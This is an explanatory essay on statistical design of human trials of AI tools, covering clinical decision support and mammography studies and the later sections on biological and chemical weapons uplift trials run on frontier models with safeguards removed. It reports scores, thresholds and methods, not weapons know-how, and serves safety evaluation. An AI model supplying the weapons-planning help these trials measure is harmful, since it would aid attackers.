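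The AI group also received coaching along with the software. In February, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the comparison group, whose alerts the system recorded but did not display. Penda's managers then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told each one how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Before this campaign, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference whose confidence interval included zero. Penda had also fixed slow responses in the meantime, so the coaching may not explain the whole change. Still, a clinic that only buys the software has little reason to expect the full 13% reduction in treatment errors.

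### What happened to the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report the later trial, which ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025. They randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Two physicians from a Kenyan panel of six then reviewed each reported problem and decided whether it was a treatment failure. Failures included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, a diagnosis found to have been missed, and death.

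| | Rollout study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Errors physicians found in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Coaching and rankings | Yes, from March | No |
| Without AI | Treatment errors in about 57% of visits | 94 failures in 4,654 patients (2.0%) |
| With AI | Treatment errors in about 49% of visits | 102 failures in 4,693 patients (2.2%) |
| Reported effect | 13% fewer treatment errors | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

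The last two rows seem to conflict because the AI group had slightly more failures, yet the adjusted odds ratio is below 1, which favours the AI. The adjustment compares patients within the same clinic and allows for differences between clinicians. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

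An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose 4% of patients at clinic A and 1% at clinic B have treatment failures without AI, and AI cuts both rates by a quarter, to 3% and 0.75%. If 60% of the AI patients but only 30% of the others attend clinic A, the overall rates are:

with AI: 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.75% = 2.1%

without AI: 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%

The adjusted figure is therefore probably the better estimate, and it favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. But the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence. Michigan Public describes it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which gives readers little indication that the AI group had eight more failures before adjustment.

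The trial was also far too small to detect a benefit as small as the one the earlier study made plausible. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures had fallen by 13%, as rated treatment errors had in the earlier study, the trial would have had only about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000 for detecting a meaningful difference.

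A low failure rate also leaves little room for improvement. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning may barely change their outcomes.

The panel's ratings, the surrogate here, improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with AI were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But clinicians did not clearly improve at several specific tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons included only a few hundred patients, too few to rule out a real change. Clinicians could also copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, which could have improved the written plans more than the care.

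The second study does not contradict the first, but it supports a much narrower claim. The first allowed OpenAI, which had funded the study and helped to analyse it, to announce that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The second shows only that the tool's effect on patients' health over two weeks probably lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A clinic might still want the tool, because it cost about four US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. That comparison leaves out the costs of building and running the system, and the researchers decided to make it only after the trial.

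### A question that was easier to answer

The Swedish mammography trial had a clearer result, partly because its question was narrower. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, AI was used to decide whether an examination needed one radiologist or two, and to help them spot suspicious areas.

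The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The trial didn't need to show a reduction, because Gommers and colleagues had asked whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Their margin was 20%, and the upper limit of 18% fell just inside it. This is a sensible question when a tool has some other advantage, and here the AI reduced the amount of reading radiologists had to do. The trial would have needed more than a million women to have an 80% chance of showing that a 12% reduction was real. At Penda,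 by contrast, the tool was meant to improve care, so showing that care was no worse would not have been enough.

The Swedish researchers had other advantages. They were looking only for breast cancer, which doctors can usually confirm by examining tissue, whereas Penda's panel had to decide whether a lingering cough was a treatment failure. They also randomized individual women, which avoids much of the unevenness between groups that arises when a trial randomizes about a hundred clinicians. Radiologists couldn't forget to open the AI, because it sorted every examination in its group.

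Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. But sensitivity is still a surrogate measure. The reported rates imply that radiologists using AI found about 77 more cancers at screening (339 versus 262), but that only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later (82 versus 93).

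Some of the other 66 may be cancers that the next screening would have caught at a later, more dangerous stage. Others may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. The interval cancer rate is a better guide because needless diagnoses don't improve it, though it is also a proxy for what women care about most, whether they become seriously ill or die.

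### Offering a tool and using it

In most workplaces, staff can decide whether to use an AI tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of a system called SHAKED in a busy emergency department. The study, published in *Nature Medicine*, followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes shorter in the unit with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

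Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who started a shift using it for 68% of patients would be using it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. A laboratory session of an hour or two would miss most of this decline.

Yesil plausibly blames exhaustion, but the department may also have been busier late in the shift, or the doctors may have been finishing with patients whose treatment they had already decided. The doctors were much more likely to use the system when they needed a radiology consultation, so they were choosing when it seemed worth the effort. With only two units, we also can't separate the effect of the AI from other differences between the units.

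When use of a tool is optional, a trial can measure the effect of offering the tool or the effect of using it. Researchers measure the first with an intention-to-treat comparison, which compares everyone who had access to the tool with everyone who didn't. The second is the difference the tool makes when someone opens it.

Suppose two similar groups of doctors each see 1,000 patients, including 300 difficult cases. One group has an AI tool and uses it only for the difficult cases.

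| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 300 difficult patients | 120 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| 700 simple patients | 70 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 160 (16%) |

Offering the tool reduces errors by 3 percentage points. Using it reduces them by 10 points. Because the doctors used it for 30% of patients, dividing the first figure by that share gives the second:

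effect of using = effect of offering ÷ share of patients for whom doctors used it = 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 points

A study without a control group can mislead if it compares patients for whom doctors chose to use the tool with patients for whom they didn't. In this example, the error rate would be 30% with the tool and 10% without it, so a helpful tool would appear to triple errors. A useless tool could look good if doctors used it only for easy patients. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a study with this weakness. Doctors chose for each patient whether to use an AI that drafts notes from recorded conversations, and the visits without it served as the comparison group.

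The division is valid only if the tool makes no difference to patients for whom nobody opens it. That was probably untrue at Penda, where the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI. These clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The 10-point reduction in errors also applies only to the difficult patients. Making doctors use the tool for every patient would probably annoy them and would not reduce errors by 10 points overall.

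A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool mostly needs to know the effect of offering it, because its doctors will sometimes get tired and ignore software. A developer needs to know the effect of using it, to decide whether to improve the advice or the way staff receive it. Low use can make a tool look safer than it is. If a tool causes harm in 2% of the cases where doctors use it, but they use it for only 30% of patients, the overall rate of harm rises by just 0.6 percentage points. That rate could increase if a redesign leads doctors to use the tool more.

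Evaluations also need to define "use" precisely. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that half of the clinicians in the emergency departments it covered used an AI note-taker, but that the tool produced fewer than 9% of the notes. At Penda, the AI checked notes automatically, so the relevant measure was whether clinicians acted on its advice. Agweyu and colleagues' panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Better advice from a newer model might change little if clinicians responded to it the same way.

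### Observation and learning between colleagues

People may work more carefully when they know they are being studied. If this affects both groups equally, the comparison is still fair, but there may be fewer mistakes left for the AI to prevent. The comparison becomes unfair if researchers or managers watch one group more closely. In the first Penda study, only clinicians with AI received their personal scores and rankings, so some of the improvement could have come from knowing that managers were checking. A third group that received scores and coaching based on the hidden alerts, but no live AI, would have shown how much of the improvement came from this. Researchers can also check whether observation has changed how people work, without adding a group, by comparing the control group's records from before and during a study.

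Penda's two groups worked in the same buildings, so spillover between colleagues could also have reduced the measured benefit. One Penda clinician wrote in a survey that better notes had produced a "ripple effect on non users of AI". The hidden alerts suggest that this effect was small, because the share of the comparison group's visits that started with a red signal stayed at 45–50% throughout the study.

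The later trial may have had a bigger problem of this kind. It began four days after the first study ended, in mostly the same clinics. If the researchers assigned clinicians without regard to their earlier group, about half the control group had just spent up to 11 weeks using the tool and may have kept habits they learned from it. A software error also briefly gave some control clinicians access to the AI, though this affected only 45 visits.

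Randomizing whole clinics would limit spillover, but Penda had too few clinics for this to work well. The trial's planners assumed a certain degree of similarity among patients of the same clinician. If patients at the same clinic are equally similar, a trial that randomized the 16 clinics could not have matched the actual trial's precision with any number of patients, because each additional patient at a clinic adds less new information. One unusual clinic could also have distorted the result.

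### Updates and rare harms

Penda kept adjusting AI Consult's instructions and alert thresholds during the first month of its rollout, then based the main results on the weeks that followed. This is a practical compromise, since staff can report problems early without mixing several versions in the final result. The model that clinicians had in the later trial is less clear. Agweyu and colleagues name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patients enrolled in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the label is inexact.

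Using one version of an AI program throughout a trial makes the result easier to interpret, but that version can be outdated by the time the result is published. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the Swedish trial used version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. The first women were screened in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared almost five years later. Much of that delay was unavoidable, because a cancer can take two years to appear and researchers can't count it until then. A hospital with a newer version has to judge whether the old result still applies, and could check by running both versions on stored images from women whose later diagnoses are known.

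Serious harm is usually too rare for even a large field trial to measure well. At Penda, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. The data are compatible with AI preventing most such events or nearly doubling them (95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio 0.30 to 1.94). The reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI, but it is hard to recognise a death that happened because a green signal reassured someone. The trial's abstract describes the tool as "safe", but the discussion includes the more careful warning that the absence of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

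### Withholding the tool and imposing it

During the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate saw a clinician in the comparison group. The AI produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the system hid them from the clinician. The patient died. Reviewers judged that the alerts might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen and followed them.

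The case looks worse in hindsight than it could have looked at the time. About 40% of visits in that group ended with an unresolved red alert, so such an alert was not a clear sign that a patient was about to die. No one yet knew whether the tool helped patients, and the comparison group received the care Penda had provided before the tool was introduced. An infant in the AI group also died after several red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen because the display was still unreliable.

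Researchers usually justify withholding a treatment from a control group on the grounds that they don't know whether it works, and the later trial suggests that this uncertainty was real. It is harder to justify producing urgent warnings that nobody reads. A senior clinician could watch the hidden alerts and step in for the most dangerous ones, if the threshold were high enough to keep the work manageable. Some control patients would then benefit from the AI, so the trial would underestimate its value, but this seems acceptable when the alternative may be an avoidable death.

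Using the tool in real care raises the question of patient consent. In the first study, an ethics committee accepted the general consent that patients give at Penda, because the company was introducing the tool anyway and the researchers used only routine data. In the later trial, patients gave written consent after hearing that clinicians might use AI. This respects their wishes better, but it changed who took part. The researchers excluded people who were too impaired to consent or needed immediate emergency treatment, so the trial provides the least evidence about some of the patients for whom a missed or wrong warning would matter most.

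## Deciding whether a result supports a high-risk use

A hospital may want to know that a tool causes a serious failure in fewer than 1 case in 10,000. Even a test with no failures supports that claim only if the test is very large.

Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of a failure and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

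(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

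### Many judgements of few cases

Judgements in human studies are rarely independent. If 450 people each judge the same 10 cases, the study has 4,500 judgements, but a case that fools one person will probably fool others. The effective sample size is the number of independent judgements that would give an equally precise average.

Let *m* people judge each of *k* cases. Each judgement has variance σ², and two people's judgements of the same case have correlation ρ. The sum of the *m* judgements of one case has *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of that case's average:

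(σ² ÷ *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Averaging over *k* independent cases divides this by *k*. An average of *N* independent judgements has a variance of σ² ÷ *N*, so setting the two equal gives:

*N* = *km* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1, *N* is 4,500 ÷ (1 + 449 × 0.1), or about 98. Another 450 people would raise it only to 99, because with ten cases it can never exceed 10 ÷ 0.1, or 100. If 45 people judged 100 cases each, the number of judgements would be the same but the effective sample would be about 833. The nurse study had many participants (462) but few cases (ten patients).

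If none of the 4,500 judgements were a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.07% if the judgements were independent, but about 3% with an effective sample size of 98. Even 3% may be too low, because the formula for effective sample size ignores the correlation between one person's answers to different cases. If some kinds of patient reliably cause failures, the number of cases matters most, since ten randomly chosen patients could easily miss a kind that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients.

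### Testing against a harm limit

A finding of "no significant difference" means only that the data are compatible with no difference. In a small study, they are usually compatible with a large difference too, yet developers and hospitals often take the finding as a sign of safety. Two invented trials show how misleading this can be. In both, the hospital has decided beforehand to accept at most one extra harmed patient per 100.

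| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each group | 200 | 10,000 |
| Harmed without AI | 4 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Harmed with AI | 4 (2%) | 250 (2.5%) |
| Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | 0 (−2.7 to 2.7) | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) |
| Statistically significant harm? | No | Yes |
| Shown to be within the limit? | No | Yes |

The small trial found no difference, but the AI could still be more than doubling the rate of harm. Only the large trial meets the hospital's condition, because its whole interval lies below one point, even though it found a real increase in harm. The Swedish mammography trial used the same logic with a 20% margin.

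The hospital has to set the limit before seeing the data; otherwise it could choose one just above the top of the interval. Over 100,000 visits, a limit of one percentage point allows up to 1,000 extra harmed patients, which seems far too many if the harm is serious. But stricter limits require much larger trials. If AI makes no difference to a 2% rate of harm, a trial needs about 3,100 patients per group for an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below one percentage point. For a limit of a tenth of a point, it needs about 310,000 per group. Few trials will be that large, so a hospital worried about rare harms will also have to introduce the tool gradually and keep counting harms.

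Poor conduct makes a study meant to show safety easier to pass. Contamination of the control group makes a benefit harder to show but safety easier to show, so outsiders have more reason to ask how researchers checked for it when the claim is about safety.

### Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. Anthropic had published its results that May in the system card, the safety report released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

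Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

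Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But the company considered 2.53 too close to the lower limit to rule out a dangerous capability, so it released Opus 4 with stricter protections than Sonnet 4.

Treating a near miss as a failure was sensible because the ratio was very uncertain. The company did not explain what the ± figures mean, but if they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4 runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. A control score of 22% instead of 25% would have pushed Opus 4's ratio past the limit of 2.8. On the same assumptions, Sonnet 4's interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.5, below the limit.

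The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, was less useful because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore give grounds for reassurance or doubt, but it could not have shown significant added risk by Anthropic's own definition.

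A ratio of planning scores also doesn't translate directly into risk. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker than real-world scenarios and that it was unsure how measured uplift carries over to them. It used a probabilistic model to make that connection, so the limit of 2.8 depends on the model's accuracy.

### Human trials in 2026 system cards

For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic replaced the ratio with an absolute benchmark. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virus. The rubric included 18 possible critical failures, each enough to ruin the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. That group averaged 4.3, and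 the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6.

An average is an odd benchmark for misuse because one success could be enough. If eleven of the twelve participants had averaged 4.5 critical failures and the twelfth had written a flawless protocol, the mean would have been about 4.1, still far from the benchmark. The best protocol actually had two critical failures, but no successes among twelve people is compatible with a success rate of up to 22% among similar biologists.

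A second trial had a better benchmark in this respect, because a single plan that was both credible and substantially improved by the model would have met it. None of the ten participants produced one. Anthropic described no control group for this trial, so graders had to judge how much the model had contributed.

By September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company was treating its strongest models as if they could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It said it was difficult to be fully confident either way, and it applied the matching protections. Its process also lets it skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the capability frontier. Skipping them makes sense because the company has already made the cautious decision, and another trial can't change it. The company then needs to know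 whether the protections work, which an uplift trial with safeguards removed can't show.

Anthropic still had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 met a higher threshold, the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists that someone would need to develop a new weapon. It concluded that the model did not, relying largely on experts who had worked with the model. Two of three chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a score of zero.

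In a separate defensive exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without one. Such impressions can be very wrong, as they were for the developers in METR's study.

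*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique from the same month, agrees with the company's conclusion but objects that it may depend on fewer than ten experts. The objection seems fair, because if none of three experts gives a model the top rating, up to 63% of comparable experts might still do so. The critique also faults the company for disclosing no independent assessment of this risk, although outsiders had examined other risks. An independent reviewer couldn't make up for the small number of experts, but could check whether the confidential evidence supports the conclusion.

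### A framework with fixed criteria

In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, a team mostly from Amazon, proposed a more formal decision rule in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested it on an unreleased model with 527 participants who had little relevant training. The scenarios were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and experts scored each plan four to six times without knowing which plans involved AI.

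Participants worked in one of three ways. Some planned without AI and then revised their plans with it, some had no AI at all, and some had AI from the start. This let the researchers measure the model's help with new plans separately from its help with existing ones. For "material uplift", a measure had to meet two conditions in both comparisons:

- the improvement is statistically significant, after a correction for testing many measures
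- the improvement is at least 10% of the measure's scale

Only the radiological scenario met the rule. The developers added training data and updated the content filters, then repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The study was far larger than Anthropic's, and the team fixed its criteria beforehand, so nobody could change them after seeing the results. But the rule is lenient as a test of safety because it tests whether the data prove danger, so uncertainty counts in the model's favour. If the true improvement on one measure were exactly 10% of the scale in both comparisons, each estimate would fall below 10% about half the time. If the estimates were independent, both would reach 10% only about a quarter of the time, even in a very large study. Showing safety would require the top of the interval to be below 10%.

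Requiring uplift in both comparisons is also hard to justify. Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one domain, the model had significant but opposite effects on new and revised plans. Under their rule, a model that greatly helped people starting from nothing would not count as giving material uplift if it made existing plans worse, even though an attacker could use it from the start.

The two companies' rules can lead to different conclusions about the same result. Sonnet 4 raised the average score by 17 points, which is well over 10% of the scale, but Anthropic considered it acceptable because the ratio was only 1.70. An increase from 5% to 15% is larger than one from 60% to 90% when measured as a ratio (3 versus 1.5), but smaller when measured as a difference (10 versus 30 points). Neither measure is wrong, but readers can't compare "below the threshold" across companies without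 knowing which measure each company used.

### The dispute over statistical power

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

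On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, but chemical analysis confirmed the protein for only three with AI and two without. With five people per group, a difference is significant on a standard exact test only if one group has at least four more successes than the other. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike.

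Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They prefer detailed records of where people go wrong. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Details like this, which a success rate would not capture, led the researchers to suggest that refusing to give detailed instructions for common laboratory equipment might be a useful safeguard.

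*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for formal trials. It recommends that researchers choose a main outcome and calculate the sample size in advance, and that they treat a new causal claim as well supported only if *p* is below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. Without better information, they should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 170 to 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 0.005 threshold.

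Variation between people makes large samples and randomization more necessary, not less, because nobody can tell from five people whether the AI or their aptitude made the difference. In their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of about 100 people with AI to see a success that happens 1% of the time. But 100 people would have only a 63% chance of including even one such success. By the rule of three, the study would need about 300 people for a 95% chance.

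Their best argument is that nobody using these studies currently faces a yes-or-no decision, in which case description would often be more useful than a verdict. But seven months earlier, Anthropic had already compared an uplift ratio with a threshold and chosen a model's protections partly on that basis. The precision of the ratio matters when a company uses it to make such a decision.

The formal approach's stricter *p*-value threshold protects against false claims of an effect, which is sensible when a company says its product helps people. For a weapons risk, however, missing a real effect is the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes it more likely. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an uplift at the usual threshold of 0.05 has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. The guidelines warn that a non-significant result doesn't imply no effect, and they recommend equivalence testing,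 which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. For a safety claim, that recommendation matters more than the 0.005 threshold.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The guidelines also recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, and the Los Alamos team wants occasional large, rigorous studies from which researchers can build cheaper tests. A small pilot is a good way to find out what to measure and where a safeguard might help, but it can't show that a model is safe. The 33 guidelines haven't been tested as a set, so nobody yet knows whether following all of them makes studies better.

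### What the law asks for

Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. None of these laws specifies how many people a trial needs or how much uplift is too much, so companies largely set their own thresholds.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance. They must also design the systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The testing duty fits well with a harm limit, but the Act sets no failure rate or sample size. It also doesn't explicitly require an experiment on whether overseers catch errors, so a developer might try to satisfy the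 oversight duty with only a warning and a stop button.

Under the original Act, most high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a company or hospital needs to check which date applies to its system.

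Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not bind manufacturers but strongly influences what they submit. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users and watching for errors on critical tasks. Testing 15 people can reveal many design faults, but if none of them makes a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still be 18%. Such a test therefore shows that a device is usable but provides little evidence about rare mistakes.

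Some software for doctors falls outside device regulation. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The law doesn't require anyone to measure whether doctors do this, or whether they notice when a recommendation is wrong.

### Confidential results and reporting standards

Publishing every detail of a weapons study could help an attacker or reveal a company's commercial secrets. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results in 2025 but gave its full assessment to outside testing partners. But secrecy can also hide basic facts. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that model reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth. Researchers can negotiate a right to publish, but this is harder when they depend on the developer for access.

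McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed with 23 experts. It asks developers to state, among other things:

- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- which model version they tested, and with which safeguards
- how closely the graders agreed
- what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong
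- how long they had to interpret the results before release

When a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. This is a good compromise if the body can say that it disagrees.

STREAM covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, but most of its questions apply to both. Anthropic's 2025 account of its trial would do well on the first two questions, because it named the thresholds and the models and explained that the safeguards were off. It would do less well on the third, because it gave no figure for agreement between graders. McCaslin and colleagues cite the trial as valuable information that is worth less if outsiders can't examine the method. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a weak study can still score well if it is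 reported well.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a simple check on the wording of conclusions. A sound claim names the people and task, the AI they had, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the period. For the 2025 trial, the claim might be that among contractors with up to two days, access to Opus 4 without safeguards raised average scores for a written plan from 25% to 63%, compared with basic internet resources. Wording the result this way makes it easier to see how many more steps of argument are needed to conclude that the model is safe or dangerous to release.

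### When a result expires

An uplift study measures one model, with one group of people, at one time. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues distinguished two questions that people often confuse: how well people can use a model now, and how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A release decision depends on the second question, especially if anyone can download the model, but an uplift study measures only how well people can use it now.

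How long a result stays valid depends on what it showed. If a trial finds that a model gives novices dangerous help, the finding probably still holds for a more capable successor. A finding that a model gives little help may stop holding with the next release, or sooner if someone builds better tools around the same model. Evidence that staff catch a medical tool's errors can become outdated even when the tool improves, because the new version may make fewer obvious mistakes but still make the subtle ones.

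Evaluators can rarely repeat a full trial for every model version. Anthropic ran its April 2026 trials on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and used automated tests to argue that the released model had comparable capabilities. This argument is reasonable for two versions of one model a few weeks apart, but it weakens as models diverge, because two models with equal test scores may differ in how well they explain things to a confused user.

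For medical devices, the FDA lets a manufacturer describe planned updates and how it will test them in advance, and then make those changes without a new application. A hospital could ask its supplier for a similar agreement that names the tested version and lists the changes that require a new test with staff, such as a different underlying model, a redesigned display or a new group of patients. A fixed expiry date is also useful, because users change even without a software update.

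### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures are rarer than 1 in *X* | About 3*X* independent trials without a failure, on cases like those in real use | Thousands of judgements of a few cases |
| The tool improves care | A randomized comparison with what staff use now, on outcomes that matter to patients | Higher ratings for written notes |
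| The tool does no unacceptable harm | An interval wholly below a harm limit set in advance | "No significant difference" |
| Staff catch the tool's mistakes | Catch rates for each important kind of error, under normal time pressure | Overall accuracy, or a rule that staff must check |
| A model gives attackers little help | Safeguards off, skilled and motivated users, and the top of the uplift interval below a set limit | A small trial in which nobody succeeded |
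| A model may give dangerous help | Credible signs of uplift, or failure to rule it out | Nothing more is needed to justify precautions |
| A safeguard has fixed the problem | A new test with the safeguard on, people trying to get round it, and the same limit | One retest that falls just under the threshold |
| An old result covers a new version | A list of what changed, and new human tests of anything likely to affect users | Similar benchmark scores |
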